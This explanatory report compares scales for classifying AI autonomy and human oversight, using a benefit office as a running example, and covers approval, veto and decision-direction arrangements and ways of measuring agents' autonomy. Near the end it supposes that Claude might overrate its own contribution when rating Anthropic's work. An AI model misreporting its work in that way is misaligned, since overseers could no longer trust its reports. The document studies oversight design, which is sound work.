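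The grant system is at Level 1. If an officer could approve 200 grants with one click, it would be closer to Level 2, although it could still be rated 5 under Sheridan and Verplank's wording. Reavis's distinction is useful because a person who approves a batch may know very little about any one item in it, but his draft has no obvious place for a veto. He estimates that most organisations with AI agents have no formal way to classify the agents' autonomy, but he bases this on conversations and unspecified industry surveys.

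### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues define their five levels by what the user does. They illustrate each level with the same agent, the same tools and the same request for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022.

At level 1, the user is an operator who plans the research and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a report on request and completes lines of code. At level 2, the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The user might give the agent the reading and keep the data analysis, but can take over any of the agent's work at any time.

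At level 3, the user becomes a consultant. The agent plans and does the research, and asks the user which literature to explore or whether its references are reliable. The user can pause it and request changes but may be unable to edit the work directly. At level 4, the user is an approver. The agent asks for help only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential, and the user can list beforehand which actions need approval. At level 5, the user is an observer who can read the agent's activity logs and press an emergency off-switch but can't otherwise affect the work.

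An inspector can check much of this by looking at the controls on the user's screen. If the only control is an off-switch, the user is an observer, regardless of how the product is marketed. The roles also separate two kinds of question that both look like human involvement. Before writing the final document, a level 3 agent may ask what the user wants from it, while a level 4 agent picks a format and asks for confirmation. In the benefit office, the level 3 agent would ask the officer how to treat a claimant's irregular income. The level 4 agent would decide this itself and ask the officer to approve the resulting figure of £412.

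An "approver" in this scheme doesn't approve everything, however, because the agent makes many smaller decisions without asking. The grant system is at level 4 because it does all the work up to the payment and then waits for approval. This level is second from the top on Feng and colleagues' scale, but the same arrangement is second from the bottom on Reavis's.

The term "user" is also ambiguous. Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever makes the initial request, which can be another AI agent, so a system could have an approver without any human approving anything. In the benefit office, the initial request might come from the claimant who fills in the online form, and she can't approve her own grant. An office that adopts this scale has to specify that the approver is an officer.

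### How traceable the software is

None of these scales shows what kind of software is doing the work. *A taxonomy of human–machine collaboration* (Simmler and Frischknecht, 2020) uses two axes for this reason. The first, automation, describes who does what at five levels: the machine suggests options, acts after approval, acts unless someone vetoes it, acts and then informs people, or acts without informing them. The taxonomy has no level for a person working alone because it covers only work that a machine shares.

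The second axis, technical autonomy, depends on whether people can trace how the system gets from input to output, whether the same input always gives the same output, whether the system can learn from experience, and whether it can take in new data beyond its original input, for example from other systems. At level 1, which includes simple calculators, people can trace every step, a given input always produces the same output, and the system neither learns nor takes in new data. At level 2, people can no longer trace the steps. At level 3, the same input can also produce different outputs. At level 4, the system also learns, and at level 5 it also takes in outside data.

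Simmler and Frischknecht compare two cars that drive with no human intervention. One always responds in the same way to the same information, while the other learns and exchanges data with other machines. The cars are equally automated, but the first is much easier to predict. Benefits software can differ in the same way. A program that applies published income limits and pays without notifying anyone has the highest automation and possibly the lowest technical autonomy. A chatbot that only advises officers has the lowest automation, but nobody can list all its possible answers in advance. The office can test the payment program thoroughly before launch, but it needs to keep monitoring the chatbot, even though the chatbot never pays anyone.

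The second axis has a gap because its four yes-or-no questions have 16 possible combinations of answers, and the taxonomy gives levels to only five. For example, a language model that can search the web but doesn't learn from its cases fits none of the levels. Its output varies and people can't trace it, so the model is at least at level 3. It doesn't learn, which rules out level 4, but it takes in outside data, which belongs to level 5. Many current AI agents work roughly like this. Simmler and Frischknecht acknowledge that yes-or-no answers simplify properties that come in degrees, but finer answers wouldn't fill this gap. It is easier to record the four answers and leave out the level.

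### The same system on each scale

For the comparison below, the grant system uses a language model to read documents, takes records only from a fixed set of government databases, and doesn't learn from the claims it handles.

| Scale | What it measures | Where the grant system falls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sheridan and Verplank, 1 to 10 | Who decides and who acts; near the top, whether people hear about it | 5 |
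| Parasuraman and colleagues, four ratings | Who gathers information, analyses it, decides and acts | High, high, middle, high |
| SAE J3016, 0 to 5 | Who drives, who watches the road, who deals with failures, and in what conditions | Nowhere, since it covers only driving |
| Reavis, 0 to 5 | Who decides and who acts; how much one approval covers | 1 |
| Feng and colleagues, 1 to 5 | Whether the user plans, advises, approves or only watches | 4 |
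| Simmler and Frischknecht, automation, 1 to 5 | Who decides and who acts; whether people hear about it | 2 |
| Simmler and Frischknecht, technical autonomy, 1 to 5 | What the machine can do: vary its output, learn, take in new data | 3 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, four ratings | Autonomy, complexity of goals, range of tasks, and how much the machine can change | A separate rating for each, with a low one for range of tasks |
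| Zheng and colleagues, two ratings | What the machine can do and, separately, what the company allows | Permission that requires approval, whatever the capability |

The same arrangement is level 1, 2, 4 or 5, depending on the scale, so a supplier who advertises a "level 4 agent" without naming the scale tells the office almost nothing. At level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, an officer may have to approve every payment, while on Reavis's, officers only watch for trouble.

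Sheridan and Verplank's levels 5 and 6 are hard to improve on for deciding who may release a grant, because they describe exactly the choice the office has to make. Feng and colleagues' roles are better suited to an agent that works on one long task and asks for help along the way. The four functions are most useful when the office wants to know what its officers can still see.

### The case against a single number

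Some of the strongest criticism of levels came from people who wanted more autonomy. The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Defense Department, concluded in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that the armed forces were using too little autonomy. Its task force also reviewed many department-funded studies of "levels of autonomy" and found them unhelpful to designers and even "counter-productive".

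The Defense Science Board task force objected that levels focus attention on the computer rather than on how the computer and its operator work together. It also objected that levels wrongly imply that machine intelligence comes in discrete steps, and that they suggest designers can build a vehicle to stay at one level for a whole mission. A single level doesn't fit Baum and Laux's car either, since it has separate arrangements for lanes, route and braking. The task force wanted designers to specify instead which thinking tasks belong to the person and which to the computer. This division could change with the phase of the mission and the level of command.

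Bradshaw, a researcher on human-machine teamwork, responded to that report a year later with Hoffman and other colleagues. Their paper, *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), argues against the idea that autonomy has only one dimension. It separates self-sufficiency, roughly the ability to manage without help, from self-directedness, which is freedom from outside control. A grant system that calculates every entitlement correctly but has to wait for an officer has a lot of self-sufficiency and little self-directedness. A careless office could create the opposite by letting an unreliable system decide whom to pay without any checks. The second system is obviously more dangerous, but someone who had to give each a single autonomy score might well rate them the same. According to the University of Colorado's summary of the article, the seven myths also include the beliefs that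 levels of autonomy are clearly separated and that full autonomy is always desirable.

The office can meet the objection to giving a whole system one level by giving each task its own. Feng and colleagues' roles centre on the user, which partly answers the complaint about too much attention to the computer. The Defense Science Board was judging levels as an aid to design. A level is of little use to an engineer building a drone, who needs to know what the operator sees and does from minute to minute, but it is fairly useful to an auditor, who may only need to know whether a payment could leave without an officer's agreement.

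The point about hidden dimensions is harder to dismiss. The two offices with different access to documents had the same level but very different protection against mistakes, and dividing the ten levels more finely would not have revealed that difference.

### Tracking dimensions instead

*Toward Adaptive Categories* (Engin and Hand, 2025) proposes tracking a system along three dimensions instead of assigning it to a category. Decision authority is who actually makes the decisions. Process autonomy is how far the system can run without people intervening. Accountability is how responsibility is divided among the people and organisations involved. Each dimension is a continuum, and a system can move along one without moving along the others.

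Engin and Hand give the example of an AI system that helps dispatch emergency services. At first, people make most of the decisions, and it is clear who is responsible for them. As the city relies on the system more, it does more in real time, and responsibility spreads across dispatchers, developers and city managers. This can happen without anyone changing the system's official category. They think something similar has happened in lending, where reviewers increasingly deferred to credit-scoring tools that were officially only "decision support".

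The scales also mark thresholds where oversight has to change, such as when people can no longer check every output and have to rely on samples, or when a system stops merely informing people and starts deciding. A hospital could catch the second change early by tracking how often doctors override a diagnostic system. A falling rate might mean that the system has gained authority in practice, but it might also mean that its diagnoses have improved.

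*Human-AI Governance (HAIG)* (Engin, 2025) develops the same three dimensions and rejects the idea that systems naturally progress from human control to autonomy. Many banks let fraud-detection software run largely by itself but restrict what it can decide. Several social media platforms brought back stronger human oversight of content moderation after wrongly removed posts damaged trust. A numbered scale can make such a reversal look like a failure, since level 3 appears to be a step toward level 4. Continua have no next level, though people can easily treat more autonomy as a goal on those too.

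The approach's main weakness is measurement. Engin and Hand compare their dimensions with height and weight, which doctors combine into a body mass index and then divide into categories at 25 and 30. Unlike height and weight, decision authority has no agreed unit. Engin concedes that robust, validated measures don't exist yet. Until they do, a claim that a system has moved a third of the way along the accountability dimension is a matter of opinion. Engin also concedes that no long-term study has tracked the framework across real deployments.

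### Why decisions still need categories

Even with perfect measurements, someone would have to set cutoffs, because the payment program can only release a grant or hold it. The officer handling a claim needs to know whether it requires her agreement, and the claimant's lawyer needs to be able to find out later.

Engin and Hand accept that categories are essential for making decisions, and want dimensions to supplement them. They suggest, for example, that the risk categories in the EU's AI Act could set minimum requirements while organisations use dimensions to adjust oversight within each category. They also warn against too much flexibility, which they compare to a statistical model so sensitive that it responds to noise. If the office changed its approval rules every week in response to the latest override rate, officers would soon lose track of the rules.

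The disagreement is therefore smaller than it appears. Levels are better for giving permission, because people and software can follow them, while dimensions are better for noticing when a permission no longer describes what happens. The office can keep "approval" as the written level for grants while recording how many claims each officer handles, which documents they open and how often they change an amount. If those patterns change, someone should investigate, but the written level stays the same until someone with the authority changes it.

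### What a scale has to state

Reavis leaves open how an auditor could verify that a system operates at its claimed level. Verification requires a scale specific enough for two people to classify the same system the same way, and most published scales need additions to be that specific.

The office first has to specify what it is assigning a level to. "The benefit system" is too broad, and even "grants" is unclear if the system also sets the date from which a household is paid. The office should name a task with a beginning and an end, such as everything from receiving a claim to releasing the first payment. It also has to specify whether the level describes capability, permission or practice. Otherwise, one person will write 7 because the system could pay grants on its own, and another will write 5 because it isn't allowed to.

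The definition of each level should include something an inspector can observe, such as whether a grant is paid if the officer does nothing. The scale should also specify whether one approval covers a single grant or a batch, who counts as the approver, and what that person can see. If the scale has several dimensions, users need a rule for combining them or an instruction to report each one separately.

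A level also depends on the technology and its surroundings. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", in which an independent body would state the highest level at which an agent can operate. Each certificate would cover one combination of model, instructions, tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew it if any of these changed. Even without a certificate, the office should check whether the old classification still holds if its supplier replaces the language model or connects the system to a new database.

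Finally, Feng and colleagues suggest testing an agent's level by running it on a set of tasks without help, then adding more user involvement in each round until it reaches a chosen score. The least help it needs to reach that score indicates its level. This is hard to reconcile with their view that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability. An agent that needs someone to reject its mistakes and a very accurate agent that has to stop for permission could both be rated level 4. The test shows how much help an agent needs, but an office that wants to verify a permission requirement should try to make a payment without permission.

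Before it adopts a scale, the office can give the same 20 cases to two officers and have them assign levels without talking to each other. Wherever they disagree, the definitions probably need work. For grants, the result might be:

A benefits officer who can open every document in the claim must separately approve each first payment of housing benefit. If no officer responds, the payment program holds the money. This level lapses if the model or its data sources change.

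This is longer than "level 5", but someone who has never seen Sheridan and Verplank's scale could apply it. If the office later moves its simplest grants to a veto, it will have to rewrite the first and third sentences, so everyone can see what changed.

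## Decision support and decision direction

A rule that an officer must approve each grant is fairly easy to classify, because the payment program either requires her approval before paying or doesn't. People disagree more about systems that only produce a score, a list or a suggested outcome and leave people to act on it. Such a system provides decision support if the officer is free to use or ignore its output, and decision direction if her office expects her to carry it out. In the second case the system has in effect made the decision, even though she still writes the decision letter.

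Decision direction has no standard definition, and its meaning here depends on what the organisation expects of people. That expectation may come from a written rule, a performance target or what colleagues regard as normal. People can usually still refuse, but doing so has some negative consequences for them.

### Who decides and who acts

It helps to ask who decides the individual case and, separately, who carries the decision out. For a housing-benefit refusal, the answers combine like this:

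| | A person acts | The system acts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A person decides** | Decision support: an officer weighs the system's advice, decides and sends the letter | Approval: the system prepares the refusal and sends it once an officer agrees |
| **The system decides** | Decision direction: the system settles that the claim fails, and an officer has to send the letter | Full autonomy: the system refuses the claim and sends the letter |

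A veto fits badly into this table. The closest cell is full autonomy, because the system decides and acts whenever nobody objects. But if an officer objects, she has decided that case. Nobody can classify a case until the time for objecting has passed, and perhaps not even then, since the lack of an objection doesn't show whether an officer read the file and agreed or never read it. A veto is a rule about what happens by default, and an office can also combine it with decision direction. For example, officers might have to investigate every claim on a list unless a supervisor removes it by noon.

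It is also open to dispute whether a person who approves an AI system's decisions holds the right to decide. *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* (Doshi and Moore, 2025) sets out 20 ways to divide authority between a person and an AI system. The person holds the right to decide in ten of them, and the other ten reverse the roles. Doshi and Moore place both human approval and human veto among the ten in which the AI system decides, because they regard the approver as someone who can intervene without contributing to the decision itself.

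An officer who can only accept or reject a proposed grant of £412 has the final say, but she didn't choose the amount. If she can change it to £380 or ask for another payslip, it is more natural to say that she decides. An office that requires human approval should therefore specify whether officers can change a proposal or only accept or reject it.

The mirror image is also useful in practice because it includes a position that most scales leave out, in which a person decides but needs the AI system's approval. For example, an officer's payment may go through only if a fraud check accepts it, which limits the officer's authority considerably.

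### What a scale of action leaves out

Many scales rise as the system does more of the work. Direction looks like very little automation on these scales, because people still carry out the work even though they no longer choose what to do. Reavis's draft for the Cloud Security Alliance puts systems that only inform people at Level 0. A program that lists claims for officers to investigate could be at Level 0 even if the office disciplines anyone who skips a claim, because strictly speaking the program only informs them. Zheng and colleagues put decision support at the second of their five levels of permission, below agents that carry out several steps under supervision. They recognise that advice can indirectly make people's decisions worse, but the level is the same whether or not people may ignore the advice.

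Defining levels by the user's role doesn't fully solve this problem. Feng and colleagues define five roles, from operator to observer, but none covers a user who carries out the agent's decisions. Doshi and Moore's scale records who decides but not who acts, so a system that refuses claims and notifies an officer could get the same rating as one whose refusals an officer has to type and post.

For this reason, *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) proposes distinguishing the delegation of execution, which is the work itself, from the delegation of governance, which includes setting the goal, choosing the criteria, and judging when to stop and whether to accept the result. An AI system can gain influence over governance while its share of the work hardly changes. In the benefit office, the system might begin to suggest which documents count as proof of income, and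 later suggest when an officer has checked enough of them. Officers would still do all the reading and writing, so a measure of the system's share of the work would show almost no change.

### Sixteen workers and three roles

There is little evidence about this difference in real workplaces, but *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) provides some. Lee, Lee and Mutlu interviewed 16 workers in the United States who had used an AI system at work for at least three months. Six were doctors, five worked in banking, and the study grouped the other five under "management": two crew members at a chain, a recruiting director, a marketing manager and a supply-chain analyst. In interviews of about an hour and a half at their workplaces, the workers described and demonstrated their systems. The researchers then compared who made the decision, who could contest it, who had to explain it and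 who bore the consequences when it went wrong.

The doctors' systems were what Lee and colleagues call assistants. They suggested diagnoses or flagged something on a scan, and the doctor made the final decision. The doctors mainly wanted help with checking. One radiologist wanted the software to warn him when the quality of a scan limited the software's ability to find a bleed. He also thought experts and trainees needed to see different information, though the software showed everyone the same.

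The bankers' systems were arbiters that approved or denied loans and left staff to tell the customer. A loan officer described two friends in very similar situations, one approved and the other denied, and could not explain why. Two branch managers knew of customers whose bankruptcies followed a medical-insurance problem or a natural disaster, but they had few ways to record such circumstances in the system or change the result.

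In the remaining five cases the system was a manager. It assigned shifts, stations or resources, or it made recommendations that people were expected to follow. Lee and colleagues separated these recommendations from the ones doctors received using a rule close to the distinction between direction and support. They classed a system as a manager if the organisation expected people to follow its output and they had to justify departing from it, and as an assistant if evaluating and overriding the output was part of normal professional practice. The recruiting director's software only made recommendations, but he said that once one appeared, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending".

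Arbiters don't have a fixed place in the table of who decides and who acts. If the lending software closes the application itself, it decides and acts, and the banker only tells the customer. If the banker has to reject the application because of the software's output, that is decision direction. Either way, the customer asks the banker for reasons. Lee and colleagues call this an accountability-authority asymmetry, in which workers answer for outcomes they had little or no authority over. The table doesn't show who answers for a decision, so an organisation has to record that separately.

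The study can't show how common these patterns are. The examples of each role came mainly from one line of work, so the bankers' problems may be due to banking rather than to arbiters. The researchers didn't interview customers or the people who chose the systems. A second person labelled part of the interviews and agreed closely with the first, but that check covered detailed labels such as "control", not the sorting of systems into roles. The most important case for direction is software that only recommends but that people feel bound to follow. The evidence for it comes from two people, the recruiting director and the marketing manager, which is enough to show that the arrangement exists in practice.

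### How employers direct people through software

Algorithmic management is the use of software to take over managers' tasks, such as assigning work, rating people and setting rewards. *Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) reviewed the research and found that employers use algorithms to direct, evaluate and discipline workers. It takes its definition of direction from the labour theorist Richard Edwards, who meant specifying what needs to be done, in what order and time, and how accurately. This is much broader than decision direction, since even an assembly line or a job description can direct people in this sense.

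Kellogg and colleagues find that algorithms direct workers in two ways, by recommending and by restricting. They count a recommendation as direction if its purpose is to prompt workers to make the choice the designer prefers. This definition is too broad for classifying a system, because it could include the radiologist's software, which he was free to overrule. But one of their examples shows that workers may not be free to reject what is called a recommendation. A telecommunications company gave its salespeople recommendations from a machine-learning model without showing what they were based on. The salespeople, who depended on commission, often disagreed with the recommendations about which customers to pursue and only pretended to comply. The conflict ended when the employer fired many of them.

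Restricting is harder to notice because people still make a choice. Uber's drivers could accept or decline a ride, but they couldn't see the destination before accepting, so they had trouble judging whether the trip would pay. Similarly, a benefits officer might decide from three documents the system picked out of twelve. She is formally free to decide either way, and nobody will ask her to justify her decision, but the system has narrowed what she could reasonably conclude.

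Direction can also be a good idea. Crisis Text Line, an American charity, connects people in distress with volunteer counsellors. Its software found that the word "ibuprofen" was 16 times more likely than "suicide" to predict that someone needed emergency aid, and moved messages containing that word up the queue. The response time for high-risk texters fell from 120 seconds to 39. Volunteers who chose their own order would probably have reached some of these people later. The software could set the order of replies without controlling what volunteers said, which is another reason to give each task its own level.

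When software directs people's work, the harm may appear only when the software fails. Amazon stored items in its large warehouses wherever there was space, and software told workers where to find each one. Because the arrangement followed no pattern that people could recognise, workers could not find items when the algorithm broke down. An office that uses software to direct its officers for long enough could have the same difficulty if nobody remembers how to choose which claims to investigate.

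Scales of algorithmic management can also overlook the worker's position. *Algorithmic Management*, an article on the history of the concept, describes three levels proposed by the sociologist Alex Wood. At the "conditional" level, human managers step in when the system prompts them. At the "high" level, the system can run without them, and at the "full" level, they can't intervene. These levels measure how much authority managers keep. A warehouse worker who has to fetch the next item on the screen may notice no difference between the levels, except that no manager can change the instruction at the "full" level.

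An unclear mixture of support and direction may be worse than either. *When Algorithms Manage Humans* (2025) examined how personnel practices affect gig workers' performance through their sense of what they and the company owe each other. The connection was weakest at moderate levels of algorithmic control and stronger at both low and high levels. The study tentatively explains that workers under moderate control can't interpret the system controlling them, whereas strong control can work if its rules are clear and correctable. It calls for better measures of clarity and for experiments or data that follow workers over time. The connection with wellbeing stayed largely stable across levels of control, so the results don't show that moderate control harms people in general.

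### Four practical tests

An inspector can usually tell support, direction, approval and veto apart by asking about the person's position, without examining the AI model.

As with the loop labels, asking what happens if the person does nothing separates a veto or full autonomy from the other levels. It can't settle most disputes, because the case waits for the person under support, direction and approval.

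Requiring officers to give reasons for rejecting a score puts pressure on them to follow it if rejecting it takes more work than agreeing. An officer who has to write a paragraph whether or not she follows the score is under no particular pressure. If agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a memo, the office is moving from decision support towards decision direction.

One question is whether the person making a decision sees the case before the system's recommendation. Wilson and colleagues treat the order of the human and machine contributions as a basic design choice. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* (2025), argue that designers often automate people's decisions when they mean to support them. In most systems that make recommendations, the person starts with the system's conclusion and works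 back to reasons for it, instead of reasoning from the evidence to a conclusion.

Requiring the officer to record her own judgment first is only a partial remedy. As Holmberg and colleagues point out, she still has to make sense of an analysis she took no part in, and by then she may be attached to her first answer. They describe designs that make no recommendations. One presents evidence for and against several possibilities, and another asks questions about the person's reasoning. Their case rests on argument rather than an experiment, and they accept that heavy automation may be fine where little is at stake or time is short.

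*Who is blamed for departing from a recommendation?* Staff can make a mistake by following a bad recommendation or by rejecting a good one. If managers excuse the first mistake and punish the second, staff will learn to follow recommendations. The evidence for this is in appraisals and complaint files, so a demonstration of the software won't reveal it.

These tests can miss automation bias, where an officer is free to reject a score but accepts it every time out of habit. This differs from direction and needs a different remedy, because changing the rules on justification won't help someone who never thought of disagreeing.

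### Three versions of the benefit office

In the first version, an officer opens a claim and sees a score from 0 to 100 for how likely the claim is to fail. She decides the claim and doesn't have to explain a decision that differs from the score. In another version, the system produces a weekly list and officers must investigate every claim on it. In the last version, the system prepares each refusal and sends it after 48 hours unless an officer objects with one click.

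| Test | Score | List | 48 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What happens if officers do nothing? | The claim waits | The claim waits, and a manager asks why | The refusal goes out |
| Can they refuse without reasons? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Do they see the case first? | Only if the screen hides the score until they have read the file | No | No |
| Who is blamed for departing? | Nobody, if the decision was reasonable | The officer who skipped a claim | Depends on how managers treat objections |
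| Level | Decision support | Decision direction | Veto |

The list directs which claims the officer investigates, but she still decides whether each claim is valid. A family may wait weeks for its money because the system put its claim on the list, even if the officer finds nothing wrong. The list also affects claims that aren't on it. If officers have time for 25 investigations a week and the list always contains 25 claims, they will never investigate one that the system missed, however odd it looks. The office could reserve five of the 25 places for claims that officers choose themselves.

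The 48-hour version is risky for more ordinary reasons. If an officer who usually handles 15 refusals a day is ill for two days and nobody covers for her, 30 refusals can go out unread. A refusal prepared at four o'clock on Friday goes out at four on Sunday, when the office is closed. Counting only working hours would prevent this, but it wouldn't help when an officer is ill. This version also breaks the office's hard limit that an officer must decide every refusal, because a refusal goes out even if the officer does nothing.

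### How support becomes direction

Anyone who reads the office's procedures can at least see the list and the 48-hour rule. But the version with the score can change level even when the screen, the model and the written policy stay the same.

Suppose officers each decide 15 claims a day and at first disagree with the score on three of them. After a few months, a manager asks for a short memo whenever an officer departs from the score, which is reasonable if the aim is to find out where the score goes wrong. Each memo takes 20 minutes, so an officer who still disagrees three times a day loses an hour, enough time to decide two other claims. The manager then circulates a monthly table of how often each officer departs from the score. Finally, when an officer grants a high-scoring claim that turns out to be false, this goes into her appraisal, but no officer's appraisal includes the valid claims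 they refused because the score was high.

By the end of the year, officers disagree with the score about once a day. The manager may conclude that the score has improved, but the rate would be the same if officers had stopped challenging it. Under the four tests, officers now need reasons to refuse the score, and those who depart from it take the blame. The office has moved from decision support to decision direction, though no one proposed the change. The legal position may also have changed, since the SCHUFA judgment treats a score as a decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

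Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) applies this distinction to AI at work and associates real authority with the worker's knowledge of the context. In the benefit office, however, the officer keeps formal authority while the score gradually comes to determine the decision. Espinal Maya also describes two manufacturers with the same AI tools. At one, supervisors decide how to respond to the AI's recommendations and pass instructions down, so output that supports the supervisor's decision reaches the machine operator as an order. At the other, operators can act on a recommendation or override it themselves. The comparison is an illustration, and research on who has authority to decide is scarce. Only 14 of the 120 papers in Espinal Maya's review address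 the question directly.

A system meant to direct decisions can also end up only supporting them. One crew member whom Lee and colleagues interviewed said that staff follow the scheduling system for a while after someone comes to check, then go back to what they prefer, so for much of the time the system only makes suggestions. That may be harmless for one person's station assignment, but the supply-chain analyst in the same study complained that people who ignore the system disrupt everyone else's work.

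If the benefit office wants its score to remain support, it can ask officers for reasons of the same length whether they follow the score or not, review a sample of both kinds of decision, and drop the monthly table. If it decides that consistency matters more than officers' judgment, it should call the arrangement direction and stop blaming officers for decisions they didn't make. But then the system decides refusals, which the office's hard limit forbids. The mail program won't detect this, because every letter will still arrive with an officer's name and a written reason.

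## Classifying a system and setting its permitted level

Once the benefit office has defined its levels, applying them to real software works best in a fixed order: choosing what to classify, establishing what the system can do, finding out at what level people already use it, and only then deciding what to permit. Managers who begin with the permission, because that is the part they sign, can't tell whether the level they chose changes anything. For example, if officers already approve every grant without reading it, a new rule that "an officer approves each grant" won't change how the office works.

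### What to classify

A level applies to a task or a kind of action, and rarely to a whole product, but it is less obvious how finely to divide the work. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides the research work of a leading AI company into over sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 for how much current AI automates it. Anthropic's list of similar work has 378 task types at its most detailed. To set permissions, the office can stop dividing a task once every part of it would get the same level. Document requests probably need no further division, but grants need to be split at least into claims whose records agree and claims whose records conflict.

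Capability should be assessed for the whole system, because parts that can do little separately may do more together. ExxonMobil's data-repair system has a supervisor agent that passes requests to four specialised agents. Zheng and colleagues rate each specialised agent as able to complete a task that people define. But the supervisor can have one agent find a gap in the data, another work out the cause from job logs, and another start a repair, so the whole system can pursue an open goal such as "find and fix data gaps". Zheng and colleagues therefore rate the system one level above its parts. The benefit office should likewise test capability on everything that can act together, including the document reader, the calculator and the payment software, but give permission for each action separately.

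### What the system can do

Zheng and colleagues base capability ratings on behaviour that reviewers can observe, because a level that depends on a particular model or benchmark soon goes out of date. Observable behaviour can still be hard to rate, since systems at different levels may both produce a forecast. A program that forecasts a market only from past figures gets their lowest rating, while an agent that also uses market sentiment and the company's own business knowledge is rated one level higher.

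An error rate for each task would be more useful to the benefit office than a general rating. The office could run the system on 500 old grants that experienced officers have rechecked, using a copy of the software that can't pay anyone. If the system gets ten wrong, its measured error rate is 2%, but with a sample that size the true rate could plausibly be between about 1% and 3.6%. This range matters when the office decides whether to review grants.

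The test should also measure what the system can do with a small amount of human help. Feng and colleagues observe that several AI companies' safety frameworks ask whether an agent can autonomously complete a worrying task, such as earning its own revenue. An agent that fails alone but succeeds after one simple approval carries much the same risk as one that needs no help. If the benefit office's officers tend to click "approve" without reading, the office should test what the system could do with an officer who does that.

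### How people already use it

An assessor can start by inspecting the code that implements an agent, which Cihon and colleagues (2025) proposed as a way to estimate the agent's autonomy. Feng and colleagues accept this as a preliminary check because it takes few resources and doesn't require running a possibly risky agent, but they object that it doesn't capture how the agent and its users interact. In the benefit office, the payment program's code can show that no grant is paid without a recorded approval, but not whether the officer opened the file.

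Usage records fill part of that gap. Anthropic's study of Claude Code found that experienced users approve actions automatically more often. It also measured how long the agent works before it stops. Among the longest-running sessions, this time rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, a repost of the findings. The rise was smooth across model releases, so better models probably don't explain all of it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* mentions growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements as other likely causes.

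Anthropic concludes that users give its models less freedom than the models could handle. It cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But Anthropic also notes that METR's figure measures how long a person would need, not how long the model runs. A model might do five hours of human work in a 45-minute session, so comparing the two times doesn't show how much capability is unused.

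Records also depend on the software's settings. Part of the rise in automatic approval may reflect users changing Claude Code's default to suit their preferences, and the default has since changed on several plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a classifier, a program that allows or blocks each action and tries to stop those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After this change, users would approve fewer actions themselves even if none had become more trusting. An assessor should therefore note the default setting and the date next to every figure.

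The main advantage of these records is their size. A later analysis by Anthropic covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people, far more than any inspector could watch. The benefit office has similar records on a smaller scale, because its payment program stores the time of each approval. If an officer approved 40 grants in ten minutes, an inspector can tell from those times, without interviewing her, that she didn't read them.

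### Anthropic's index of its own work

Some work leaves no record of approvals, so an assessor has to reconstruct how people did it. In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development Claude, its model, performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index's scale, which Epoch AI developed. It runs from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26% of the work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

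Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude then researched how staff carry out each kind of task and how much AI takes part, and a separate Claude model assigned the level.

The AL4 definition doesn't distinguish between what the AI "can complete" and what staff let it complete. It also doesn't specify what the supervising person does. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August, so supervision can hardly mean that someone watches each step.

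Percentages like these also depend on what the assessor counts. If the benefit office let its system pay all grants on its own, but do nothing else without a human, it would have automated a third of its types of decision but 60% of its individual decisions. Both figures are correct, so a supplier could report whichever sounded better.

According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that AI companies have no standard method for this kind of measurement and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries its own risks. For example, Claude might overrate its contribution when the records are vague.

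### Whether two assessors agree

An obvious check is to have someone else rate the same tasks. Zheng and colleagues want different reviewers to reach consistent conclusions about similar systems, but leave testing for that consistency to future work.

If two people rate the same tasks separately, the percentage on which they agree can be misleading when most tasks belong at one level. Suppose two assessors sort 40 kinds of action into approval and veto. Both choose approval for 28 and veto for 4, and they disagree about the other 8, with four disagreements in each direction. They agree on 80%, which sounds good. But each of them chose approval for 32 of the 40, and two people who assigned levels at random in those proportions would still agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A standard statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

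κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. At 0.38, the office should probably rewrite its definitions before it relies on anyone's ratings. If it rates systems on all six levels, it can use weighted kappa, which gives more weight to a disagreement between approval and full autonomy than to one between approval and veto.

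Agreement between raters doesn't prove that their ratings are right. Two copies of the same model, or two officers with the same training, may agree because they make the same mistakes. A better test of Anthropic's index would be to have the staff who do the work and outside reviewers separately rate a random sample of the categories without seeing Claude's ratings.

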